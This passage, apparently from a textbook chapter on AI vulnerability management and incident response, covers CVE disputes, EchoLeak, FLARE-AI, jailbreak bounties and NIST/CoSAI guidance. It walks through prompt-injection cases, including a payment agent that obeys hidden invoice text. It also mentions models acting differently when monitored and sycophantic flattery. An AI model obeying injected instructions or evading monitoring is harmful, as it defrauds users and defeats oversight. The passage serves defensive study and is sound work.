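The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps companies and researchers deal with newly found security holes, defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) applies this definition to machine learning. Under it, a vulnerability can come from a design decision, a configuration or a change in the system's surroundings, as well as from a programming error. For example, stickers on stop signs became a security problem for image classifiers only when engineers put classifiers into self-driving cars.

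Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that many serious complaints about AI, such as reports of bias, may not count as vulnerabilities in the accepted sense. They propose the broader term "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design, even if there is no attacker or security policy involved.

| Case | Vulnerability under CERT's definition? | Flaw under Cattell and colleagues' definition? |
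|---|---|---|
| A user gets past a model's refusals and obtains weapons instructions | Yes, if the developer's ban on such answers is a security policy | Yes, because the developer meant the model to refuse |
| A hiring model gives equally qualified applicants from one group lower scores | Usually not | Yes, if the developer presents the model as unbiased and the difference is more than chance |
| An assistant reveals one customer's record to another | Yes | Yes |
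| A chatbot endorses whatever its users say | Usually not | Yes, though it takes many conversations to establish the pattern |

Spring and colleagues leave fairness out of their analysis because they don't treat it as a security question. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 would likewise have been a flaw but not a vulnerability, since the users it flattered weren't attacking anything. But the same excessive agreement would be a vulnerability in the retailer's assistant if a customer could get an undeserved refund by insisting that a manager had approved it, because it would let an outsider break a security policy.

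Under the wider definition, whether a behaviour counts as a flaw depends on what the developer has said about the model's purpose, so a developer could have fewer flaws by promising less. Cattell and colleagues therefore want developers to document intent and scope in detail, and they want a procedure for adding common uses that the developer didn't foresee. The word "unexpected" is also awkward, because everyone now expects some jailbreak to work on almost any model. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the word but keeps most of CERT's wording, and extends the policy from security to safety and other undesirable effects. This version is probably easier for staff to apply, since they can compare a report with a policy more easily than with somebody's expectations.

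### Handling a report step by step

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has pointed out that weaknesses in machine learning are often harder to pin down than software bugs but can be easy to exploit. This affects every step of the routine.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2* recommends a dedicated email address or web form for reports about ordinary software, so that they reach the people who can fix the problem. Reports about AI need more detail. Somebody who complains about Claude may have used any of several versions, with or without extended thinking, on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface or inside another company's product. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and found that most collected only the model's name or left the other details to free text. The forms ranged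 from 7 to 53 fields. A long form speeds up the recipient's work but discourages people from reporting. Reports about sexual images of children need separate handling, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime, but few of the systems gave guidance on this.

Reproducing a software bug usually means repeating the same steps on the same version. A language model given the same prompt may produce the bad answer in only 2% of attempts. An engineer who tries the reported prompt 20 times has a 33% chance of seeing the problem, and could easily close a valid report. The engineer would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance. The provider may also have changed the model since the report. Cattell and colleagues note that users of hosted models usually can't see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce the problem after the provider has dealt with it.

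Some single failures aren't worth reproducing. Users expect a spam filter to miss the occasional email, and a report of one missed email leads at most to a small update to the training data. A report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter is far more valuable. Cattell and colleagues say reports of bias are the hardest to check, because the report may itself rest on a biased sample. The vendor can also reject a sound report on statistical grounds that no outsider can verify. They propose automated checks for reports and an independent panel to settle disputes.

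Security teams commonly rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how easily an attacker can exploit a weakness and how bad the direct consequences are. Spring and colleagues applied it to a weakness in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. An attacker can craft inputs that make such a classifier give wrong answers of the attacker's choosing. The attack may be possible over a network, automatically, without an account and without any action by the victim, so the weakness gets the worst rating for ease of attack. Scorers must also assume the reasonable worst case, and because one of these classifiers might be steering a car, the weakness scores 10.0. A single vulnerability identifier covering every classifier trained this way would carry that score even for one that only sorts photographs.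 Spring and colleagues suspect that the fault lies with CVSS, which also fits medical devices and industrial controls badly.

CVSS also has no category for many of these harms. It rates impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a biased hiring score barely raises the severity rating. Academic researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted severity ratings to distinguish harm to individuals from harm to society. A slight bias affecting a million applicants could do more damage than one leaked record, though no single applicant would notice it.

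At the next step, CERT distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the impact but leaves the weakness in place. For learned behaviour, the closest thing to a fix is retraining the model, changing its design or narrowing its purpose. Retraining is slow and can alter behaviour that was already acceptable, so owners often choose mitigation instead. Spring and colleagues discuss a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two well-known programs for detecting people in images. Nobody knew what to change in the programs, but a site's owner could require uniforms or install infrared cameras, which are much harder to fool with a pattern. The retailer's database rule is also a mitigation, since it leaves the assistant as easy to manipulate as before.

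People disagree about how fixable jailbreaks are. Google has said that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who break models' safeguards professionally, replied in AI Frontiers that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims can be true, because a developer may be able to block a known class quickly but can't promise that nobody will find another. This holds whether or not one accepts Vassilev's theorem.

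After a software patch, an engineer reruns the original exploit along with the regression tests. For a model, rerunning the reported prompt shows much less, because the developer may have trained the model to refuse that prompt while a reworded version still works. BenchJack's second round of attacks exposed the same problem in patched benchmarks. A better retest uses variants that whoever made the fix hasn't seen, and repeats them often enough to estimate a success rate. If 300 independent new variants all fail, the rule of three puts the success rate for variants of that kind below about 1%. The testers should also send legitimate requests to check whether the model has started refusing those too.

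Disclosure of a weakness in code is usually timed to the patch. A learned weakness may never be completely fixed, so the finder and the developer need to agree on a disclosure date some other way. They also need to agree on how much to publish, since a useful warning can name the affected models and the harm without including a working prompt. Spring and colleagues observed in 2020 that machine learning researchers tended to publish attacks without warning anyone first, whereas most security researchers gave the vendor time to respond.

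### The dispute over CVE identifiers

Much of this work depends on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs it with CISA's sponsorship, and more than a hundred other organisations can assign identifiers. An identifier usually refers to one weakness in one product. Scanning tools detect which software a company has installed and look up the matching identifiers. When US rules require government agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which requires a CVE identifier for every entry. The people who would have to deal with a weakness can therefore miss it if it has no identifier.

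Spring and colleagues asked in 2020 what would happen if machine-learning flaws got identifiers, using the gradient-descent weakness as a test case. CERT/CC had published a note about it but had not given it a CVE identifier. Under the rules at the time, a weakness counted as a vulnerability if the product's owner said so. Otherwise, the organisation that assigned identifiers was expected to accept a weakness that violated a product's security policy, and could accept one with some other negative impact. If the function at fault could not be used securely, all affected products shared one identifier. No secure way of training a model by gradient descent was known, so Spring and colleagues concluded that the weakness deserved an identifier under a literal reading of the rules.

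Several of CERT/CC's own analysts disagreed and would rather have listed it as a category of weakness, like "buffer overflow", than as a vulnerability in a product. Nobody owns gradient descent, so nobody is responsible for repairing it. Attackers can't supply inputs to every model trained that way. Many organisations also require staff to fix anything with a CVE identifier promptly, but the only remedy for this weakness was to surround the model with other defences. The paper ends without a recommendation.

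It also considers giving identifiers to particular trained models, which have versions and usually an owner. Advice could then be more specific, such as using infrared cameras to counter the T-shirt pattern. But as far as anyone knew in 2020, every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences, so every released model would have had entries that stayed open indefinitely. Researchers who thought an entry would harm their reputation might have stopped sharing their models. The number of entries was a smaller worry, because Spring and colleagues expected at most several hundred a year, compared with about 20,000 for all software. There may have been a precedent, since Apple dealt with CVE-2019-8760 by improving the machine-learning models in Face ID.

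NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes the opposing view, that models should not receive vulnerability identifiers (CVEs). NVIDIA compares a model to a database that answers every query as designed. If an application lets strangers send the database raw queries and they extract private data, the application is at fault. NVIDIA argues that jailbreaks and training-data extraction likewise exploit a model's normal operation, and that the application should have limited access or filtered the output. On this view, a CVE for a model would only repeat that models as a class are open to such attacks. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for weights that an attacker has poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger sets off bad behaviour. People can track and remove such a file because it is distinct from other models.

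NVIDIA is right about weaknesses that all models share, because an entry recording that a particular model can be jailbroken would add no new information. Its argument is weaker for a jailbreak that works on one version of a model and fails on the next. In that case the developer has fixed a specific flaw, and an identifier would let customers check whether they still use the affected version. Neither side's proposal would help much with biased scores or flattery, which don't breach confidentiality, integrity or availability.

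### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The CVE system worked well for EchoLeak, a weakness that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An outsider could have exploited the weakness to extract sensitive information from the Microsoft 365 services connected to a user's Copilot. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* calls it "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to click on anything.

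Microsoft reserved the identifier CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April 2025 and published the entry on 11 June, according to the copy of the record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft fixed the service on its own computers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no attack on a customer.

Unlike the gradient-descent weakness, EchoLeak affected a named product with a single owner who could fix it, and it breached confidentiality. It also satisfies NVIDIA's condition, because the identifier belongs to the application and not to the language model inside it. Even so, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports two different severity scores, 9.3 (Critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (High) from the National Vulnerability Database. Both organisations agreed that an attacker needed no privileges and no help from the user, so they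 probably disagreed about how far the damage could spread.

An identifier has some use for customers even when they have nothing to patch. Microsoft's *CVE 2026 42824* covers a later weakness that also let outsiders extract information from Copilot. Microsoft says it had already dealt with the problem completely and published the advisory for transparency. A company that sees a second entry of this kind for the same product may reconsider which files it lets Copilot read.

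### One weakness in many products

Weaknesses recur across AI products partly because many products run on the same underlying model and inherit its behaviour. Separate models can also share weaknesses because they learn from similar data by similar methods. The T-shirt pattern, for example, fooled two detectors of different design that had learned from the same collection of images. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warns that a flaw in one general-purpose system is often present in others like it.

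A researcher who reports a flaw to only one developer may leave other companies' users exposed, as happened when Google released models with a data leak that OpenAI had already patched. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting separately to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

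Flaw Reporting for AI, or FLARE-AI, is an attempt to replace those forms with one. It grew out of a 2024 workshop and a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which named three obstacles: AI had no culture of reporting flaws, few channels for doing so, and no legal protection for outside evaluators. The proposals that came with it included a standard report form, disclosure programmes at AI companies with protection for researchers, and a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports to everyone affected. Longpre, Zhu and their colleagues then consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations and released FLARE-AI as a working demonstration on 1 July 2026. A report goes through it like this:

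1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the site refers the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material.
2. The first two answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
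3. The site turns the answers into a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients. These may include the developer, government agencies, incident databases and coordinators such as CERT/CC.
4. The reporter downloads the report and chooses who gets it. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy.

Reports to CERT/CC arrive through its case-handling platform, VINCE. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists then review the report, look for the same weakness in other companies' products and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with everyone affected. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project from Carnegie Mellon, says the specialists can issue CVE identifiers. In 2020, her colleagues treated identifiers for machine-learning flaws as a thought experiment.

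At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, so for other recipients the demonstration produced little more than a file and a list of addresses. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had already found, and their comments improved the form. Whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs is still unknown. It also does not provide the legal protection that the 2025 paper called for, which Longpre and colleagues still consider essential.

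CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* announced that CISA would open its own successor to VINCE on 17 September 2026, and that all reports to CISA must go through it after 17 November. Reports sent through FLARE-AI's link to VINCE will still reach CERT/CC, but reporters who want CISA to act will probably need to submit them another way.

### Bounties and disclosure programmes

Developers can also invite reports. In September 2025, NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI) published AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, which applies vulnerability disclosure methods to AI safeguards. It covers bounty programmes, which pay people for finding ways past a safeguard, and disclosure programmes, which give people somewhere to report what they find. The advice draws partly on AISI's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

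Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the principles for a disclosure programme. The programme should have a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. Before opening it, the developer should review the safeguards itself and deal with the weaknesses it already knows about. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing an attack. The magazine Professional Security adds that a developer without mature security management might mishandle the reports it receives. NCSC and AISI also warn that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

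Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed what the leading developers offered in August 2026:

| Developer | Jailbreaks it accepts | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, bug bounties | Those that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants only; a non-disclosure agreement; grading against a rubric that participants can't see; no publication without consent |
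| Anthropic, Cyber Jailbreak programme | Those that yield help with cyberattacks from Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone; no non-disclosure agreement and no payment; publication at a time agreed with Anthropic; freedom to tell other affected developers |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | None through their security programmes, which cover conventional security flaws | Google points users to feedback buttons and a legal form, SpaceXAI to an email address |

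Anthropic's two sets of terms differ sharply, although both concern dangerous misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic set up the open programme after the US government had reportedly forced it to suspend access to Fable 5. Another explanation is that instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous after the jailbreak that produced them stops working. That is a reason for more secrecy about the outputs, but not a good reason to forbid a researcher from ever saying that a jailbreak existed, as Anthropic's bounty terms do even for jailbreaks it has resolved.

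Results are much harder to find than terms, partly because of the non-disclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long repairs take, so that policymakers and the public can judge how secure the models are. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper tried an informal channel. He emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

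### Arguments against wider reporting

More reports mean more work for whoever has to check them, and NCSC and AISI expect this to take considerable resources. AI-generated bug reports have already overwhelmed open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Some of the reports are surprisingly accurate, so maintainers can't ignore them. The CVE programme has also grown rapidly, and a CISA official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* expects AI to accelerate that growth.

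Better forms help, because a recipient can reject or reproduce a structured report faster than a rambling email. But FLARE-AI also makes it easy to send one report to a dozen organisations, which may each repeat the same checks. A coordinator could avoid this by checking the report once and then alerting everyone affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose such a clearinghouse for jailbreaks, modelled on what CERT/CC has done for software since 1988. The US government has a similar scheme for software, Gold Eagle, which uses VINCE to receive and sort reports.

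Publishing a jailbreak can help attackers for longer than publishing a software bug. Once customers install a patch, the bug is of little use against them, but a jailbreak that one developer has blocked may still work on a competitor's model or on open-weight copies that nobody can update. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers shouldn't post powerful jailbreaks on social media before a fix. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, and let them warn governments and other developers privately.

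Keeping weaknesses secret permanently isn't safe either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that some researchers who refuse to sign the agreements publish their jailbreaks on X, and that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in attacks. Secret reports can also leak. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so it helps that FLARE-AI keeps no copies. But the recipients do keep copies, so the risk of a leak grows with each organisation that receives a report.

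The hardest dispute to settle is who grades reports. A developer that advertises how well its models resist attack has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. It may also prefer not to acknowledge a report at all, because a record that it knew of a danger could support a negligence lawsuit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a developer overruled the expert, its leaders would have to sign off and the decision would appear in published statistics. Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which should at least make grades easier to compare.

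Both men would benefit from better treatment of people who break safeguards, but Cattell and colleagues had proposed an independent panel for flaws in general two years earlier. The best argument for letting developers grade severity is that they know who uses a model, through which products, and what other defences are in place. NCSC and AISI list rating severity without such knowledge as an unsolved problem. If the developer had to supply those facts, an outside panel could still apply a published rubric, and the developer would have less room to dismiss a report on its own.

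## Detecting and responding to incidents

Staff who manage vulnerabilities try to deal with weaknesses before they hurt anyone. They don't always succeed, and some harm comes from weaknesses nobody had reported. Incident responders then have to notice the incident, stop it and repair the damage.

### Weakness, near miss and incident

The wholesaler's payment agent has a weakness if it obeys instructions hidden in an invoice, whether or not anyone exploits it. Suppose a fraudster sends a large invoice with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to pay a different account. The agent prepares the payment, but the clerk who approves large payments notices the unfamiliar account number and stops it, which makes this a near miss. An incident occurs when the fraudster tries again with a $2,000 invoice, which needs no approval, and the agent pays it.

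*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guidance, defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computer system, and an adverse event as one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. It uses the US legal definition of an incident, which also covers imminent threats, so the clerk's discovery may already count as an incident even though nobody lost money. Each organisation has to set its own criteria for declaring an incident. Whatever criteria the wholesaler sets, it should record the near miss, which gave the same warning as the theft at no cost.

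### Why response depends on monitoring

A manipulated agent is harder to notice than a crashed server because it keeps working, and its wrong payments look much like its correct ones. Suppose the agent pays 2,000 invoices a month, and 1% of them are fraudulent, at $2,000 each. If the wholesaler learns of the fraud only when unpaid suppliers complain a month later, it will have lost about $40,000. Comparing account numbers with an approved list every night would usually limit the loss to one or two payments.

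Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations that rely too heavily on prevention can suffer longer once an incident occurs. It recommends stronger detection, partly because an AI system's behaviour can change during operation.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST in March, surveys what makes such monitoring difficult. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025: one for federal staff, one for outside experts and a larger one for NIST's AI Consortium. The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and adding others through citations, searches and attendees' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. The survey is a good guide to the problems practitioners raise, but it doesn't measure how common or harmful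 each one is. The papers it reviewed also date from June 2025 or earlier, before the agent incidents of 2026.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The examples in the last column apply them to the retailer's support assistant.

| Category | Question | What the retailer might monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of order queries it answers correctly |
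| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times and failed database connections |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | How often customers misunderstand an answer or ask for a person |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to get another customer's records |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Whether it keeps conversations longer than privacy rules allow |
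| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether it pushes many customers into debt they can't afford |

Workshop attendees talked about human factors proportionally more than the papers did, while the papers gave more space to security. Rao and colleagues think this may mean researchers have neglected human factors. Sycophancy is one of those factors, so a company that monitored only for attacks could have missed it in GPT-4o.

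Logs are often scattered across several systems. A single payment may involve the model's provider, the wholesaler's software, a supplier database and a bank, each with separate records. Investigators have to match these records to see what the agent read and what it then did. Delays between the parts of a distributed system make this harder, especially when several agents work together.

Organisations also share little about their incidents. The public databases of AI incidents use different criteria, and one attendee complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Attendees didn't know where to report problems with a model's behaviour, as opposed to conventional security holes. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, since a report may expose them to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets. An assessor who estimates likelihoods from public databases will therefore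 learn of spectacular failures more reliably than common ones.

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or performance. A monitor can detect that suppliers have started using a new invoice layout, but checking whether the agent now misreads more invoices requires knowing the correct amounts. Rao and colleagues report that such reference answers are often late, expensive or unavailable after deployment.

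A system may also behave differently when it detects monitoring. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the survey, lists methods for catching deceptive behaviour as underexplored. Monitoring has an advantage over testing here, because if it covers all real use, a model that behaves well whenever it detects monitoring has to behave well all the time. The remaining dangers are unmonitored use and misbehaviour that the monitors fail to recognise.

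### NIST's guidance, AISIRT and CoSAI

Nelson and colleagues' guidance replaced a 2012 NIST handbook. Incidents were relatively rare then, and a separate team could usually finish its work within a day or two, then meet to discuss what it had learned. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues want staff to share lessons as soon as they identify them. They also treat incident response as part of everyday risk management. They leave out detailed procedures because these change too fast and vary too much between technologies, so an organisation that uses AI has to look elsewhere for them.

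Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in 2023. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* describes the team's work as responding to threats and incidents that arise from AI and leading research into how to handle them. Two of its leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, presented their early lessons at a security conference in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*.

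Much of the difficulty AISIRT describes is in diagnosing the problem. In *Creating an AI Security and Incident Response Team*, McIlvenny asks how anyone can tell a design defect from poisoned training data or an attack when a system starts behaving oddly. The answer matters because each cause needs a different fix, whether correcting the design, cleaning the data or blocking the attacker. The Software Engineering Institute's *Best Practices and Lessons Learned in Standing Up an AISIRT* (2024), a podcast with McIlvenny, describes a remit that includes conventional cyberattacks, attacks on machine learning and combinations of the two, so the team draws on experts in both security and machine learning from across the university. Machine-learning specialists alone might overlook a stolen password, and conventional security staff might not think of the training data.

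The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, gives more detailed instructions in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The framework follows NIST's stages and adds the AI-specific work at each one. It sorts security incidents into five groups, by whether they concern data, models, deployment, infrastructure or interaction with users. CoSAI also recommends writing a playbook for each type of incident, explaining how to recognise it, rate its severity, contain it, recover from it and tell people about it. Playbooks save time during an incident, but they only cover the types of incident that somebody anticipated.

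### Responding step by step

Investigators can reconstruct the theft of the wholesaler's $2,000 only from records, so logging has to be in place long before the theft. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so CoSAI recommends keeping the raw output along with the user's prompt, the system prompt, the settings and the model version. Investigators also need the documents the agent retrieved, the tools it used and an identifier that links all these records to one session.

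Such records often contain personal data, and Microsoft says that strong privacy defaults, such as minimal logging and short retention, leave investigators with less evidence. It advises organisations to settle this conflict before an incident. The wholesaler might keep full records of payments for 90 days and let only a few people read them. It also needs to decide who can switch the agent off, because otherwise staff who notice a theft on a Sunday night may have to search for somebody with the authority to do so. In CoSAI's sample scheme, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers carry it out, and lawyers advise.

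Detection relies on automatic monitors, complaints from users and warnings from suppliers. Monitors that read conversations produce many false alarms, because harmful conversations are rare. For example, if a service has a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, a monitor that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 95 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alert in 100 is correct. Reading them all, at two minutes each, would take about 42 people working full time.

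Staff can rank alerts by potential harm, or look for signs that rarely have an innocent cause. A payment to an account not on the approved list is one such sign, and software can check for it without interpreting text. CoSAI adds that monitors built on language models need their own security controls, since attackers can target them too.

In triage, responders check that the incident is real, then estimate its severity and urgency. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival, because staff are limited and a later report may concern the worst harm. For an AI system, responders must also find out whether the odd output had a cause they can isolate. The wholesaler's engineers could run the saved invoice 200 times in a sealed copy of the system, with the same model version and settings, and then 200 times with the hidden text removed. If the agent diverts the payment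 in 60 runs with the text and in none without it, the text is almost certainly the cause.

The cause also determines the kind of incident. CoSAI lists an agent that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks" as an example of an agent taking unexpected actions. If somebody had planted an instruction that "thanks" would trigger, the same action would be the result of a prompt injection, and the responders would need to find the planted text and look for the person who wrote it.

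They also have to find out how far the incident has spread. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search may let an incident continue on systems that nobody is watching. The wholesaler should search its other invoices for hidden text, including those the agent paid correctly, and check any other software that reads them.

To contain the incident, the wholesaler can withdraw the agent's permission to make payments. The agent can keep reading invoices while clerks pay them by hand, which is slow but safe. CoSAI recommends different measures for different designs, such as isolating a suspect data source or clearing an agent's memory. It also recommends copying evidence for investigators before containment. The wholesaler would lose money if it waited for copies while the agent was still paying a thief, and withdrawing the permission destroys very little evidence. It can therefore withdraw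 the permission immediately, then copy the agent's memory before clearing it.

Among its measures for simple chatbots, CoSAI suggests lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary. A lower temperature makes unlikely answers rarer, which helps if the harmful answer is one of them, but it makes the harmful answer more frequent if that answer is already the most likely.

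Recovery means removing the cause and returning the system to normal use. If an update introduced the fault, the owner can roll back to the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A rollback wouldn't help the wholesaler if the previous model also follows instructions in hidden text. It can also bring back faults that the newer version fixed, and an older model may not work properly with instructions and tools written for its successor. The wholesaler would do better to have separate software reject any payment the agent tries to send to an unapproved account. CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack before restoring service, then restoring it in phases under closer monitoring. For example, the agent might handle only invoices under $500 from long-standing suppliers for the first two weeks.

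The wholesaler must also tell those affected, in this case one unpaid supplier, in line with its legal and contractual duties. An incident in which a health chatbot has given thousands of people bad advice is harder to handle, because each person received different wording. A search for one phrase would miss most of them, so staff have to search by meaning and then tell each user which advice to disregard.

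### When rollback is slow or impossible

All of these measures assume that the owner controls the system. A developer that has released a model's weights controls only its own copies. Rao and colleagues report that an attendee at one of the workshops described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The developer can remove its download page and publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch. It usually has no logs of what people do with their copies, no way to withdraw a tool from those copies and no complete list of users to notify. Businesses may adopt the correction promptly, but a criminal who benefits from the fault will keep the old version.

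A developer that hosts its model can withdraw a version within hours, but its customers may need much longer to switch to another. A customer may have written its instructions, output checks and staff training around one version, and have tested only that one. A replacement that is better on average can still fail at the customer's task, so the customer needs time to repeat its tests. If the developer withdraws a faulty version overnight, customers have to choose between an outage and an untested substitute, but if it leaves the version running while they prepare, they remain exposed to the fault.

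Customers can shorten the delay by keeping a second version tested and ready, or by keeping enough trained staff to do the work without AI. Both cost money even when there are no incidents. Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts state which responsibilities a provider takes on and when it may act on its own, for example by switching off a service immediately. CoSAI would make providers responsible for the model's basic robustness and the security of the computers that run it, and customers responsible for prompts, filtering and incident detection within their own products. Under this division, the wholesaler would be expected to notice the stolen payment, even if the model's susceptibility to hidden text made the theft possible.

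### What a review should return

CoSAI recommends reviewing an incident within one or two weeks of resolving it, and concentrating on faults in the system instead of blaming individuals. Staff who expect punishment have a reason to leave out the mistakes the organisation most needs to know about. Each resulting task should have an owner and a deadline. For the theft, the review should produce at least a test, a revised risk estimate and a vulnerability record.

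The testing team gets invoices with hidden instructions that vary in wording, position and language, plus ordinary invoices that the agent should still pay. As with any retest of a model, whoever makes the repair shouldn't see all the invoices. OpenAI built a similar evaluation after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The team should also find out why its earlier tests missed the weakness. If they all used visible text, they were very unlikely to detect this attack, and the wholesaler trusted the clean results too much.

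The risk assessor uses the incident to revise the likelihood of another. Suppose the register listed one such theft every five years, and the assessor trusted that figure about as much as a real five-year record containing one theft. After six months of operation with one theft, the combined record has two thefts in five and a half years, or about one every 33 months, so the estimated rate nearly doubles. It would rise further if the original figure had been little more than a guess. The assessor should also compare the actual loss, including the clerks' extra hours, with the loss listed in the register.

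The staff who manage vulnerabilities get a record that the agent treats text in invoices as instructions. It lists the affected versions, the steps to reproduce the problem and the current mitigation. The new payment rule mitigates the weakness but does not fix it, so the record should stay open. If the weakness comes from the underlying model, the wholesaler should also report it to the model's developer.

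The near miss should have gone through the same review. The wholesaler could have blocked the second invoice if it had examined the first one after the clerk stopped it.

### The objection from irreversible harm

A thief may return stolen money, but nobody can bring back a patient who died of an overdose or recall a pathogen that is already spreading. Critics can fairly object that incident response comes too late for such harms, however well people carry it out. The harm from an incident is roughly

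h + r × t

where h is the harm done before anyone could react, r is the further harm per hour, and t is the number of hours until containment. Better monitoring and faster response reduce t but have no effect on h. In the invoice fraud, h is one payment and most of the possible loss comes from repetition. In a fatal overdose, h is a life.

The Therac-25 accidents support both the objection and a reply to it. No response could have undone the first overdose, in June 1985. But the manufacturer might have prevented the five known accidents that followed over the next year and a half if it had understood the first and stopped the machines. Even when each injury is permanent, a quick response can protect the next person. This reply fails when a single event does nearly all the damage, as the release of a dangerous pathogen might.

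The less an incident response can do to limit harm, the more evidence of safety the organisation needs before release. Suppose an AI system in a hospital sets 100,000 drug doses a year, and a seriously wrong dose kills the patient. If the hospital will tolerate at most one such death in ten years, the system may fail only once in a million doses. By the rule of three, supporting that claim takes about three million independent trials without a failure. If a pharmacist checks every dose and catches 99% of the serious errors, the system may make one serious error in 10,000 doses. Supporting that claim takes about 30,000 trials, which is still a lot of work but feasible for a hospital. The calculation assumes that the pharmacist catches the system's errors as reliably as other errors. The hospital would have to test that too, because people tend to trust a machine that is usually right.

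Random trials aren't enough to show that a model is safe when the danger comes from attackers. For a hosted model, the developer needs strong evidence either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that its safeguards will hold against skilled attackers. For released weights, it needs strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, since users can remove the safeguards. If the evidence doesn't meet that standard, the developer can still host the model and postpone releasing the weights until it has learned from the incidents that follow. Releasing the weights first isn't safe, because the developer can't monitor use or withdraw access after the release.

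## How organisations connect the four activities

The results of an incident review help only if another team uses them. The people who test an AI system, keep its risk register, handle vulnerability reports and respond to incidents often have different managers. A hypothetical case shows what they need from each other.

### A support agent that can refund $200

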